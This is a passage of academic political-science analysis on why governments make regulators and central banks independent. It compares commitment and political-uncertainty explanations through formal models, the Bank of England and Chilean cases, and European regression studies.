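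The two chambers also fought over procedure. The House wanted the EPA to meet a stricter standard of evidence and to allow cross-examination at its hearings. Established industries supported most of these changes. They had much of the information the EPA needed, while many of the factories that the rules for new plants would cover had not been built and had no one to represent them. The Senate had both proposals removed. The House also tried to let the EPA defend itself in court without the Justice Department, which is close to the president and could undermine a rule by defending it half-heartedly. In the end the department kept overall control of cases, but the EPA's lawyers gained a formal role in planning them.

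This is a detailed illustration of the theory but a weak test of it. McCubbins and colleagues infer what each chamber wanted partly from the same debates they set out to explain. They also assume that the 1972 ruling took Congress by surprise. In *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994) use an imagined clean air law to suggest a different possibility. One faction insists on protecting all clean air, and another insists on allowing some deterioration. If neither can compromise, they may write both positions into the law, or say nothing on the point, and leave the courts to decide. The coalition then has no single intention for officials to depart from.

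Evidence from another field is less favourable to deck-stacking. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. When the agency in charge asked for comments, it responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help.

In a 1989 reply to McCubbins and colleagues, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that an enacting coalition has to guard against both straying officials and coalitional drift, which later coalitions cause.

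A coalition can use hearings, budget threats and the power to dismiss agency heads to keep its officials in line, but its rivals inherit these powers if they win an election. Giving up the powers helps protect the agency from rivals, but it also gives the coalition's own officials more room to stray. A coalition therefore has more reason to insulate an agency when it worries more about losing elections than about its officials straying.

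Procedures that courts enforce can help with both problems, because they do not depend on who holds office. The Sierra Club, for example, won its case against the EPA while Nixon was president. A procedure that merely alerts Congress to a wayward agency helps the enacting coalition only while Congress is still inclined to act.

### Where a statute can protect an agency

A coalition gains nothing by accepting a clumsy agency if its rivals can repeal the law as soon as they win. Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, therefore compared presidential with parliamentary systems. American laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal because a bill has to get past several veto players. In a parliamentary system where one party has a majority, the next majority can repeal what the last one enacted.

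An American agency is easier to defend than to create, because its defenders need to win at only one stage rather than at all of them. Moe notes that a weaker coalition, or allies who come together for a single vote, can save an agency whose original supporters have dispersed.

Moe and Caldwell's argument implies that a party in a parliamentary system has little reason to burden its own agency with rigid procedures, because those procedures would give the agency little protection, and that the party should design agencies to work well while it governs. This argument does not easily explain Labour's decision to make the Bank of England independent in 1997, since a later majority could reverse it. Labour must have wanted something other than a legal barrier against the Conservatives, or expected a reversal to be difficult for other reasons.

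Even in the United States, a statute protects an agency less than the theory suggests. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Lewis (2004) notes in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* that such closures might lead us to doubt that structure makes policy durable. In 1981, nine years after creating the CPSC, Congress rewrote its procedures and told it to rely on industry's voluntary standards wherever they would work. Congress made these changes in a large budget law, which gave the agency's defenders little chance to stop them separately.

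Most agencies also need new money from Congress every year. The difficulty of legislating hurts them here, because their opponents only have to block an increase. And a divided Congress cannot protect an agency from the courts, as the Supreme Court's June 2026 decisions on the removal of agency heads showed.

### Is an insulated agency a worse one?

Moe assumes that insulation usually makes an agency less effective. This is plausible for rigid mandates and slow procedures, but less so for protections that help an agency keep good staff. Bednar (2025) argues that as presidents gain more control over an agency, it may struggle to hire experienced experts, which leaves it less able to carry out even the president's own policies. If so, a coalition that protects professional staff from dismissal may get an agency that is both more durable and more capable.

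Insulation may also serve the majority of voters better than Moe's account of entrenched winners suggests. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, notes that elected politicians nearly always stand somewhat to one side of the majority's position. Suppose most voters want a policy of 0, presidents alternate between wanting −4 and 4, and career officials want 3. Policy is always 4 away from what most voters want if the president has full control, and always 3 away if the officials do. If policy ends up halfway between the president and the officials, it alternates between −0.5 and 3.5, and is on average only 2 away.

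The result holds only if the officials' views are reasonably close to the majority's. If the officials wanted 10, the halfway policies would be 3 and 7, and voters would do better with full presidential control. A coalition may well create this situation if it fills an agency with its most committed supporters before leaving office. The benefit Stephenson describes comes from moderate insulation, and a coalition trying to defeat its rivals has no particular reason to stop there.

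### Groups that rarely win

The three agencies Moe studied date from 1970 to 1972, and the groups behind them were environmentalists, unions and consumer advocates. Environmental and consumer groups in particular had seldom controlled public policy and had good reason to think their influence would not last. The cases show that groups in this position tried to secure their gains in law, but not what groups that usually win would do.

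Under this theory, parties that usually win should insulate less, as in the example of the party that expects to govern more than five-eighths of the time. De Figueiredo criticises Moe for treating political uncertainty as a constant when it varies. Japan's Liberal Democrats, for instance, governed continuously from 1955 until the early 1990s. In de Figueiredo's own model, where elections are fairly predictable, only the group that is unlikely to win insulates its programmes.

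The business groups in Moe's cases do not supply the missing comparison. They were used to having influence and asked for agencies that politicians could intervene in, but they were trying to weaken agencies they had opposed from the start. To learn whether confident winners keep control, we would need to compare agencies they wanted with agencies that insecure winners created in the same country and period.

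### Power and cooperation

In his 2005 article, Moe argued that economists and many political scientists had too kind a view of political institutions, because they tended to explain them by how they helped everyone involved cooperate. This makes sense in a market, where people who expect to lose from a deal can refuse it. But people who lose a vote cannot refuse the agency the winners create, unless they leave the country.

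A defender of the cooperative view could reply that the winners can compensate the losers. Moe answers that such bargains are difficult to negotiate and enforce, and that winners who do not need the losers' votes have no reason to compensate them. A defender could also reply that the losers have accepted democracy as a whole, including the chance of losing. Moe objects that most people were born into their political system and never agreed to it. Even if a constitution benefits everyone, that would not explain why a particular agency is structured as it is.

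He accepts that cooperation matters. Legislators and interest groups must agree among themselves before they can impose an agency on anyone else, and they bargain because they expect to gain that power. He also concedes that whether an agency counts as cooperative depends on whom we include, because it benefits the people who agreed to it and may harm the rest. Calling an institution cooperative or coercive therefore doesn't explain why its creators wanted it.

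Moe's most telling example is one economists often use to illustrate commitment. In the seventeenth century, English kings had trouble borrowing because they could refuse to repay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that when Parliament and independent courts gained power over the Crown, its promises became believable and it could borrow more easily. On the usual reading, limiting the king's power helped both him and his lenders. But Moe points out that the kings had resisted fiercely, and that it took violence and revolution to settle the matter. The new limits made the Crown's promises more credible, but the kings accepted them only because their opponents forced them to.

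## 1991 to 2002: how the two explanations overlap and how to tell them apart

Economists had treated the independent central bank as the clearest case of a government binding itself. During the 1990s, several scholars argued that politicians might also make a central bank independent to restrain their successors. Gilardi quotes three of them: John Goodman, Alex Cukierman and Susanne Lohmann.

Goodman wrote in 1991 that politicians usually want to keep their freedom of action, but will change the central bank's status "to bind the hands of their successors" when they expect a short time in office.

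In 1994 Cukierman gave a reason why a party might want an independent central bank even if everybody agreed about inflation. Parties disagree about what the government should spend money on. A government that controls its central bank can have the bank create money to pay for its plans. If the bank can refuse, the government has to rely on taxes and ordinary borrowing. The party in office may therefore make the bank independent so that the opposition, once in power, has less to spend on things the party considers unimportant.

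Suppose that spending paid for in this way is worth 10 to the party that chooses it and 2 to its rival, and that each loses 6 from the resulting inflation. A party then gains 4 when it governs and loses 4 when its rival does. If it expects to govern less than half the time, it does better with a bank that refuses to finance the spending. This party has no time-inconsistency problem, because it would want to spend the money every time it held office. It gives up the chance only to stop its rival from doing the same.

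Lohmann accepted the credibility argument and added that politicians grant independence because they expect to be in opposition one day. Her evidence concerns the German Bundesbank, which resisted political pressure better when the country's veto players disagreed. In *Federalism and Central Bank Independence*, Lohmann (1998) points out that politicians can influence a central bank through appointments as well as threats. Germany's federal system obstructed both, because the state governments had a say in federal legislation and in choosing some members of the bank's council. A chancellor therefore could not easily carry out a threat or fill the council with allies. Her study is better evidence of how the Bundesbank stayed independent than of why politicians had wanted it to be independent.

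### Why a change of government weakens promises

The two motives are hard to separate partly because elections make a state's promises less reliable. Gilardi points out that a change of government is one way policymakers' preferences change over time.

The water network from the earlier example costs £100 million to build and £10 million a year to run. Suppose everyone knows that the present government would never hold bills below a fair level, but there is a 40% chance that a party willing to do so will take over just after the network opens and stay in power. Investors would earn 8% a year under the present government and 1% under its rival, an expected return of 5.2%. They want 8%, so they do not build.

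The government could offer investors a higher return to make up for the risk. To average 8%, they would need to earn about 12.7% if the present government survived, so bills would have to bring in £22.7 million a year instead of £18 million. If the government could create a regulator that its rival could not easily direct, it could get the same network for £18 million a year.

This government is honest and is not tempted to break its own promise. It wants to constrain its rival, as in the political-uncertainty explanation, in order to make its promise believable, as in the commitment explanation. Finding that insecure governments create more independent regulators would therefore not refute the commitment explanation. Stronger evidence against it would be that insecure governments also insulate agencies in fields where nobody has to sink money into pipes or sign a long wage contract, such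 as food labelling, because a party that protects its labelling rules from the next government is probably not trying to reassure investors.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Insulation restricts the government that creates it as well as its successors. Under the commitment explanation, a government insulates an agency in order to restrict itself. Under the political-uncertainty explanation, it accepts restrictions on itself in order to restrict its successors, and Gilardi infers that a coalition will do this only when the restrictions fall mostly on other people.

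One way to tell these motives apart is to imagine a law that would make the central bank independent the day after the next election. A government that feared only its rivals would like this law, because it would keep control of interest rates until the election. But the law would do almost nothing for a government trying to persuade unions and employers that inflation will be low next year.

Few governments pass a law quite like that, but some come close by acting in their last months in office or by giving their own allies the first long terms on the board. It therefore helps to ask how long a government expected to be bound by its own restriction, and how much influence it kept in the meantime. The answers don't always settle which explanation applies. The honest government with the water network might also be content with a delayed law, since its investors fear only the other party.

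### De Figueiredo's model

In a 2002 journal article, de Figueiredo turned Moe's argument into a formal model. Two groups compete for office over an indefinite number of periods, and one governs in each period. The group whose choice we are considering governs with probability γ. The group in office runs its own programme and can shut down its rival's.

A group receives 1 in any period when only its own programme is running and 0 when only its rival's is. If both are running, each group receives β, which is less than 1. Each period's payoff has δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is also less than 1.

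The first time a group governs, it can insulate its programme. The programme then runs for ever, whoever is in office, but it works less well, so the group receives only a fraction α of the usual payoff. α is low when insulation makes the programme much less effective, for example because the agency can do little without long hearings and lawsuits.

Suppose that the rival does not insulate its own programme and will shut down any programme it can. If the group leaves its programme unprotected, it receives 1 now and 1 in each later period when it governs. If it insulates, it receives α now, α whenever it governs and αβ whenever its rival does. Adding up the discounted payoffs, the group should insulate if

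α > [(1 − δ) + δγ] / [(1 − δ) + δ(γ + (1 − γ)β)]

The table shows this for δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real agencies.

| Chance of office (γ) | Total payoff without insulation | Total payoff with insulation if α = 0.6 | Insulation pays if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.70 | 4.11 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 4.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 7.30 | 5.19 | 0.84 |

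If one group governs 30% of the time and the other 70%, and insulation preserves 60% of a programme's value (α = 0.6), only the weak group insulates. The strong group's programme will be running most of the time anyway, so it has little reason to accept a less valuable one. Once the weak group has insulated, the minimum α at which the strong group would also insulate falls slightly, to about 0.77, which is still above 0.6.

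A group that is certain to govern forever has a γ of 1, so under the formula it would insulate only if α exceeded 1, which is impossible. This is the biggest difference from Rogoff's model, in which the same government stays in power throughout and still gains by handing control of interest rates to a conservative banker. De Figueiredo's groups have no investors or wage bargainers to persuade, so a group certain of keeping power gains nothing by restricting itself.

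"Political uncertainty" is also a slightly misleading name for the motive. An election is most uncertain when each side has an even chance, but in the model a group has most reason to insulate when it is nearly sure to lose. De Figueiredo acknowledges that his disagreement with Moe depends partly on how uncertainty is defined. The model supports Moe if uncertainty means a low chance of winning. If it means an unpredictable result, greater uncertainty makes it less likely that only one group insulates. With even odds, the two groups face the same calculation, so they tend either to both insulate, when doing so has few drawbacks, or to both leave their programmes exposed.

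### When rivals leave each other's programmes alone

Groups that cannot insulate their programmes may still be able to protect them through mutual restraint. In a version of De Figueiredo's model without insulation, each group leaves the other's programme running as long as the other has always done the same. If either group breaks the arrangement, both shut down each other's programmes from then on.

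A group gains by keeping to the arrangement if β is greater than (1 − δ) + δγ. With δ = 0.9 and even odds of governing, β must be above 0.55. A group that governs 70% of the time needs a β above 0.73, because it has less to fear from retaliation. If β is 0.6, two evenly matched groups would each get a total of 6 from restraint and 5.5 from conflict, so they would keep to the arrangement. The 70% group would get 6 from restraint but 7.3 from conflict, so the arrangement would break down.

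Even odds can therefore sustain mutual tolerance without any insulated agencies. The prospect of losing office sustains this tolerance more than doubt about when the loss will happen does. If the groups alternated in office every period, a β of about 0.53 would be enough, since each would know that punishment was coming in the next period.

In both cases β must be more than half, so the two programmes together must be worth more than either alone. De Figueiredo thinks this is common because policies may work better when they last, groups may dislike risk, and two groups may care most about different things. In the earlier illustration β was 0.5, which was too low for tolerance.

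This part of the model fits parliamentary systems, where, as Moe and Caldwell had argued, parties gain little by insulating agencies. De Figueiredo adds that evenly matched parties may not need to insulate them.

### Confident winners and a weak party

Moe's cases did not show how groups that expected to keep winning would design an agency. De Figueiredo offers early American radio regulation as an example. By the mid-1920s stations were interfering with one another's broadcasts, and nearly everyone wanted the government to allocate frequencies. The broadcasters who led the campaign had hardly any organised opponents. In 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission and told it little more than to serve the public interest. In 1934 Congress gave its successor, the Federal Communications Commission, much the same discretion and again limited the courts' power to review its decisions.

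This fits the model, because the broadcasters had little reason to fear whoever would control the agency in the future. But the radio commission also had five members with fixed terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. Congress left the commission's decisions unconstrained but gave its members some independence from the president. The case also has no losing side, so we cannot use it to learn how a confident winner treats a rival it regularly beats.

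Tariffs do offer such a rivalry. Republicans controlled both chambers in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in five. Republicans generally raised tariffs and Democrats lowered them, and each party undid much of the other's work. In 1934 the Democrats, in power again, gave the president authority to negotiate lower tariffs. De Figueiredo, following other scholars, argues that they did this because presidents of either party answer to the whole country and so tend to favour freer trade than Congress does. On this account, the weaker party protected its tariff policy, something the stronger party had never tried to do with its own.

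However, the Democrats did not insulate tariffs in the usual sense, since they gave control over them to an elected politician. They also held very large majorities in 1934, so they would count as the model's weak group only if they judged their future by the previous sixty years rather than by the election they had just won.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what we should expect to find under each motive.

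| Question | Commitment | Political uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Who insulates? | Governments whose promises people doubt, even if they are likely to stay in office | Coalitions that expect to govern less often than their rivals |
| When in the term? | Early, before people invest or settle wages | While the coalition still has the votes, often just before it leaves |
| In which sectors? | Those where results depend on what outsiders expect, such as money and utilities | Those where the parties disagree most, such as labour or the environment |
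| For what audience? | Investors, lenders and wage bargainers | The coalition's own supporters |
| With what mandate? | A simple goal that outsiders can check | Detailed instructions that preserve the coalition's policy |
| What if the government is electorally safe? | It still insulates if it might be tempted itself | It keeps control |
| What if there are many veto players? | The law is believable without an agency, but an agency is also harder to undo | The policy is safer without an agency, but an agency is also harder to undo |
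| How does the rival react? | It keeps the agency, because it needs the same investors | It tries to abolish the agency, cut its funds or replace its members |

A government's electoral safety is the best evidence for telling the two explanations apart. Timing alone is less reliable, because a group that rarely wins may get only one chance to legislate and use it in its first month, which looks like a government hurrying to reassure investors. We need to know both when the government acted and how long it expected to last.

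Veto players do not help distinguish the two explanations, because they have the same two opposing effects under either motive. The rival's reaction can also mislead, since a new government may keep an agency it dislikes because it lacks the votes to abolish it.

### The Bank of England, 1997

Labour won the British election of 1 May 1997 with a majority of 179 seats. Five days later Gordon Brown, the new finance minister, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates (*Statement by the Chancellor on the central economic objectives of the new government*, UK Debt Management Office, 1997).

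Brown's reasons fit the commitment explanation. He wanted to end the suspicion that party politics influenced interest rates, and he thought this suspicion was one reason Britain paid higher long-term rates than most of its main competitors. In its manifesto, Labour had not said that the Bank would set rates, but it had promised to reform the Bank so that decisions would be "free from short-term political manipulation". Brown repeated this phrase in the UK Debt Management Office's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997).

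A politician would give reasons like these in public whatever his motive, so the design of the reform is better evidence. The government kept the right to set the inflation target. Brown told Parliament in June that the target would be 2.5% and that the Bank would have to explain any miss of more than one percentage point in an open letter (Hansard 1997). Any investor could check this simple target, but it would have been a poor way to restrain the Conservatives, who could have changed it on returning to office.

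The government also chose seven of the nine members of the committee that would decide on rates, nominating the governor and two deputies and appointing four outside experts. The Independent reported that the City, London's financial district, broadly welcomed the Bank's independence but was slightly worried about political appointments. Brown's answer to such worries was to have the minutes and votes published.

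The Bank began operating under these terms before the law changed. Rodgers, in *Changes at the Bank of England*, dates its first independent decision on rates to the meeting of 5–6 June 1997, and Parliament did not pass the Bank of England Act until 1998. For those months the Bank's new freedom rested on a minister's letter and was protected by the embarrassment Brown would have suffered by taking it back.

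Britain had already tried a fixed exchange rate, which scholars have presented as a solution to the same problem (Bernhard, Broz and Clark 2002). It joined Europe's system of linked exchange rates in 1990 and was forced out in September 1992. By 1997 an independent central bank was the obvious alternative for a government that wanted people to believe it would keep inflation low.

The political-uncertainty explanation could fit the case, since Labour had lost four elections in a row before 1997 and might have seen itself as a party that seldom governed. But Labour then governed under the arrangement for 13 years, and the Conservatives could have repealed the law with an ordinary majority. Investors had also traditionally worried more about inflation under Labour than under the Conservatives, so Labour had more to gain by reassuring them. The Conservatives opposed the reform at first but accepted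 it in 2000, as one would expect of a party that would need the same investors.

### Winning elections with a strict central bank

A government may also have a selfish reason to restrict itself. *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026) suggests that a central bank strongly averse to inflation helps the party in power win re-election.

In their model, voters judge the government's competence from unemployment but do not know how competent the challenger is. Because they dislike risk, they will re-elect an incumbent who is somewhat worse than average. A strict central bank makes them more willing to do so, for two reasons. It holds down the inflation that people would otherwise expect from a mediocre government. It also makes an unknown challenger riskier, because it does less to protect jobs if the challenger turns out to be incompetent.

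Dziuda and Pflueger compared 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. When the central bank's legal mandate for price stability was one standard deviation stronger, a leader's chance of re-election was 7.5 percentage points higher. Cukierman's suggestion that insecure governments free central banks to constrain their successors would predict the opposite relationship. Re-election rates also rose more in countries that had to strengthen this mandate more when they joined the euro.

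Dziuda and Pflueger do not claim that these results prove cause and effect, and the euro brought many other changes. The results also depend on how independence is measured. Where the government had less say in choosing the governor, leaders were somewhat less likely to win again. This also fits their model, but it means we cannot treat "independence" as one thing when we ask whether secure or insecure governments favour it. Brown's reform combined a strict goal with a large role for the government in appointments, the combination an incumbent in the model would want.

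A politician may support a strict central banker and also press that banker to relax. Ronald Reagan supported Paul Volcker, a well-known opponent of inflation, and reappointed him to head the Federal Reserve in 1983. But Reagan's team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates before the 1982 congressional elections. In the model, both actions help re-election, or at least seem to. People know who runs the central bank when they form their expectations, but a quiet rate cut before an election might make the government look more competent than it is.

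### Chile, 1989

General Augusto Pinochet's military government made Chile's central bank independent in very different circumstances. In October 1988 Chileans voted in a plebiscite against giving Pinochet another eight years as president. The regime enacted the law on the bank's autonomy a year later, and the new board took over in December 1989, the same month that the opposition's Patricio Aylwin won the presidential election. Aylwin took office in March 1990, so Pinochet's government had to work with an independent central bank for about three months.

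The regime's 1980 constitution called for an autonomous central bank, but while the regime was secure, it went nine years without passing the law to create one. The political scientist Delia Boylan called the reform a "preemptive strike" in the title of a 1998 article, where she argued that the outgoing rulers wanted to limit what elected governments could do to their economic policies.

The legal design supports her reading. Board members serve ten-year terms, and the constitution forbids the bank to lend to the government. Such lending is the source of money that the party in Cukierman's model wants to deny its rivals. Changing the law required more than an ordinary majority in Congress, which was harder to assemble because the outgoing regime had arranged to appoint some of the senators.

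De Figueiredo's formula suggests that the regime had little to lose by insulating. With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a group with no chance of returning to office should insulate if it can keep more than 18% of its programme's value. Pinochet's supporters had some chance of winning later elections, so their threshold would have been higher, but they were clearly closer to having no chance than Labour was in 1997.

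The commitment explanation also partly fits Chile. Inflation had passed 500% in 1973, and lenders could not know how a new democracy would manage its money. But a regime that wanted only to reassure lenders could have made the central bank independent in the early 1980s, when Chile was in a severe debt crisis and badly needed their loans.

The bank's later history looks less like a fight between rivals. The opposition objected to a departing dictatorship choosing the board, but the two sides eventually agreed on two members each and a chairman both accepted, Andrés Bianchi. Centre-left coalitions then governed for twenty years and kept the bank independent. Inflation fell from about 27% in 1990 to under 9% in 1994.

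The new governments would have struggled to repeal the law, but they could have changed the bank gradually through appointments. They had a good reason to leave it alone, since many investors associated the left with the inflation of the early 1970s. The old regime seems to have created the bank mainly to restrain its opponents, who then found it useful for making their own promises believable. An agency's survival is therefore weak evidence of why its founders created it.

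### When both parties want independence

Strausz (2017), in *Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies*, shows that two parties may both gain by agreeing on an independent agency before an election, because the agency stops policy from swinging back and forth.

As a simplified example, suppose one party wants a regulated price of 10 and the other wants 20, and each party's loss is the square of the difference between the actual price and the one it wants. If each has an even chance of winning the election and the winner sets the price it wants, each party's expected loss is 50. If they instead appoint a regulator who will keep the price at 15, each loses 25 for certain.

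Both parties can gain from fixing the price even when one is more likely to win. If the party that wants 10 has a 70% chance of winning, its expected loss without an agreement is 30 and its rival's is 70. A fixed price of 13 reduces these losses to 9 and 49, and is closer to what the stronger party wants. But a party that is certain to win loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to make such a deal.

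In Strausz's more detailed model, a government regulates a monopoly whose costs it cannot observe, and the parties disagree about how much weight to give the company's profits compared with consumers' interests. Swings in output hurt both parties, because consumers lose more from a fall in output than they gain from an equal rise. But uncertainty can also raise or lower average output, and either change helps one of the parties, which may then prefer the uncertainty. Strausz finds that the two parties can still agree on a regulator that removes the uncertainty, provided the regulator's goal is close enough to what that party wants.

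Strausz separates this motive from the wish to protect a policy against rivals, which is strongest when defeat is certain and there is no electoral risk left to remove. An agreement to remove electoral risk should come before an election whose result is in doubt, have votes from both parties, and give the agency a goal between their positions. Strausz considers the American postal reform of 1970 consistent with his account.

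Steadier policy can make regulatory capture more expensive to prevent. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007) compares a regulator who is replaced when the government changes with an independent one who stays whoever wins the election. A company that wants to corrupt the first kind must wait for the election result, but it can strike a bargain with the second kind beforehand because that regulator will still be in office afterwards. Governments therefore have to spend more on preventing capture when the regulator is independent. In the model, the gain from stability outweighs this expense, and society is better off with the independent regulator.

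De Figueiredo's evenly matched groups also benefit from steady policy, but they rely on the threat of retaliation and don't need an insulated agency. Parties are more likely to want one if they doubt that the other side will keep an informal truce. A bargain between them can then serve both original motives, because each party protects part of its policy from the other and investors no longer have to guess which party will win.

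## 2002 to 2007: tests in Western Europe

Western Europe was a good place for political scientists to compare the two explanations. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, its governments created dozens of independent regulators and protected some of them much more than others. The countries also differed in how often the parties in power changed. In France the left and the right alternated in office, while in Switzerland the same four parties governed together for decades.

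Researchers first needed a measure of independence. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted one that economists had built for central banks. He thought scholars had widely accepted the commitment explanation of independent regulators but had not tested it systematically. His first test covered 33 regulators in seven countries. By 2005 he had scores for 106 regulators and was also testing the political-uncertainty explanation.

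### Scoring independence from 0 to 1

Gilardi's index has five equally weighted parts. Two cover the rules that protect the agency's head and board members. The others cover the agency's relationship with the government and parliament, its control over its own money and staff, and how much of the regulating it does itself. Gilardi sent agency officials questionnaires that asked only for facts written in the agencies' statutes. He scored each answer between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores.

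Elgie and McMenamin (2004), in *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?*, describe the rules for the head of ART, the French telecoms regulator. The president of the Republic appointed the head for a single six-year term, during which nobody could dismiss him or her.

On Gilardi's scale, a six-year term scores 0.8, protection from dismissal and a ban on reappointment score 1 each, and appointment by a single politician scores 0. If the head may not hold another government post, that adds 1, and if the law does not require the head to be independent, that adds 0. With both of those scores, the head's part of the index is 3.8 divided by 6, or 0.63. Gilardi gave ART 0.65 overall.

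Elgie and McMenamin based their index largely on his but gave ART 0.87. Half of their score depends on which of five powers an authority has, such as issuing licences and imposing penalties, and ART had all five. They also left out the agency's budget and who can overturn its decisions.

The choice of questions can therefore change one agency's score a good deal, although it seems to matter less across a large group of agencies. Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* reports a correlation of 0.82 between Gilardi's scores and a revised version by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop.

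### Utilities come first

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) compared regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors: telecoms, electricity, financial markets, competition, food safety, pharmaceuticals and the environment. The average independence score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. In 23 of the 106 cases, the score was 0 because a ministry regulated the sector itself.

A government that came close to creating an agency gets the same score of 0 as one that never considered it. Gilardi therefore used a tobit model, which estimates an underlying willingness to insulate that can fall below zero. On this scale, utilities regulators are 0.378 above regulators of food, medicines and the environment, while financial and competition regulators are 0.277 above that same group. An ordinary regression on the actual scores gives gaps of 0.32 and 0.22.

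The commitment explanation predicts this order. Utility companies have the most money sunk in networks that they cannot move. Investors in financial markets can usually take their money elsewhere, but governments still want their confidence. Food safety rules mainly protect consumers, and few people rely on them when deciding to invest.

The order is harder to explain by fear of rivals alone. Parties often disagree about the environment, yet environmental regulators are in the least protected group. But the left and the right also disagreed about privatising utilities, so a government might have insulated a utilities regulator to protect the reform from its opponents.

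The index also favours utility regulators slightly. An agency scores higher if it is funded by fees from the industry it regulates, which is easier when the industry consists of a few large companies. The funding question is worth at most 0.05 of the total, far less than the gap Gilardi found.

### A curve in replacement risk

To test the political-uncertainty explanation, Gilardi measured replacement risk, the chance that a government is replaced by one with different preferences. He multiplied the rate at which a country's governments ended by the standard deviation of their positions on the left–right scale over seven years. If governments last two years on average, the rate is 0.5 a year, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about Norway's figure. Italy in the late 1970s had short-lived governments but a modest risk, because much the same parties kept returning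 to power.

Gilardi averaged the yearly figures from 1960 to 2000. Austria had the lowest average, 0.03, and France the highest, 0.57.

In the tobit model, replacement risk has a coefficient of 1.912 and its square has one of −2.437, so independence rises until the risk reaches 1.912 / (2 × 2.437), or about 0.39, and then falls. Increasing the risk from Austria's level to 0.39 raises independence by 0.32 on the underlying scale, and increasing it further to France's level lowers independence by 0.08.

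The rise in insulation fits both explanations, because investors also trust promises less when governments change often. Only the fall helps to tell the two apart. Under the credible commitment explanation, more turnover should always mean more insulation, because turnover weakens governments' promises. Political uncertainty can explain the fall, because a party that often loses office also often returns, and its own restrictions then bind it. It therefore has less reason to use insulation against its rivals.

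De Figueiredo's model offers another explanation for the fall. Parties that regularly alternate in power can protect their own programmes by leaving each other's alone. In both explanations, the parties are concerned with their rivals rather than with investors.

The fall is also the weakest part of the result. Gilardi's main model includes the average of three measures of veto players, and he repeated the analysis with each one separately. The measures come from Witold Henisz's dataset of political constraints, the Database of Political Institutions and George Tsebelis's figures.

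| Measure of veto players | Replacement risk (standard error) | Its square (standard error) | Risk at which independence peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 1.912 (0.647) | −2.437 (1.011) | 0.39 |
| Henisz | 2.645 (0.769) | −3.651 (1.195) | 0.36 |
| Database of Political Institutions | 1.538 (0.637) | −1.917 (1.008) | 0.40 |
| Tsebelis | 1.194 (0.645) | −0.988 (1.083) | 0.60 |

With Tsebelis's figures, the curve peaks beyond France's value, so independence never falls within the range of the data. Each country has one average for replacement risk, so the 106 regulators have only 17 different values, and a few countries at the top of the range can determine whether the curve bends.

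The average also does not show how secure a government felt when it created a particular agency. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) measured the risk year by year instead. He followed the seven sectors from about 1950 to 2002, when governments created 77 agencies, and estimated how likely a government was to create one in any given year.

He used a country's long-run average risk of governments losing office as a sign of how soon a defeated government could expect to return. In countries where few people could block a change in the law, a high risk of losing office raised the predicted chance of creating an agency from 0.01 to 0.07 if a quick return was unlikely, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 if it was likely. Only the relative sizes of these figures are meaningful, but the pattern is the one de Figueiredo's model would suggest. This is better evidence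 for the political-uncertainty explanation than the curve, because it relates the decision to the government that made it.

The same study found that opening a utilities market to competition increased the chance of a new agency more under left-wing governments than under right-wing ones. Gilardi had thought that right-wing parties might be more inclined to create these agencies. The result fits the commitment explanation if investors trusted the left less and therefore needed more reassurance from it.

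### Are veto players a precondition or a substitute?

Countries with many veto players should insulate regulators more if Keefer and Stasavage's finding about central banks also holds for regulators, but less if veto players are a substitute for insulation, as Levy and Spiller argued.

Gilardi found that governments facing more veto players gave their agencies less independence. In the tobit model, independence falls by 0.079 for each point on his combined measure of veto players, with a standard error of 0.03. In the yearly study, opening a utilities market raised the predicted chance of a new agency from almost zero to 0.10 where political constraints were weak, but left it near zero where they were strong. Gilardi concluded that a country whose laws are hard to change has less need of an agency, whether its government wants to reassure investors or to restrain its successors.

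But many veto players also make it harder to pass the law that would create an agency, so a government in such a country might want a regulator just as much and fail to get one. Gilardi's figures would look the same in that case. They are therefore evidence against veto players being a precondition, but they don't establish that veto players are a substitute.

The three measures of veto players are also uncertain. They are supposed to capture nearly the same thing, but the correlation between Henisz's and Tsebelis's is only 0.24. When the Database of Political Institutions is used instead, the link between veto players and independence is no longer statistically significant. The pattern may also be limited to Europe. Gilardi reports that Jacint Jordana and David Levi-Faur found Latin American countries with many veto players more likely to create independent regulators.

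### Thirty-three French authorities

In a 2005 journal article, Elgie and McMenamin compared 33 authorities in a single country, France, ranging from the broadcasting regulator to the sports anti-doping council. The ten that regulated markets averaged 0.66 on Elgie and McMenamin's index, compared with 0.42 for the other 23.

In a regression that controls for several other influences, market regulation has a coefficient of 0.986 (standard error 0.302). Elgie and McMenamin transformed the scores before estimating it, so the coefficient is not a direct change in score. It would, for example, raise an authority's score from 0.45 to 0.69.

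This is evidence for the commitment explanation, but their index exaggerates it. Half of the index counts powers such as issuing licences, which a telecoms regulator needs to do its job but an ombudsman does not. Part of the gap may therefore come from the kind of work the authorities do rather than from any wish to free them from politicians.

Elgie and McMenamin measured political uncertainty by how soon the next election was due when the government created each authority, how many elections France had held in the previous ten years, and how often those elections had moved power between left and right. Political uncertainty has a coefficient of −0.026, with a standard error of 0.43.

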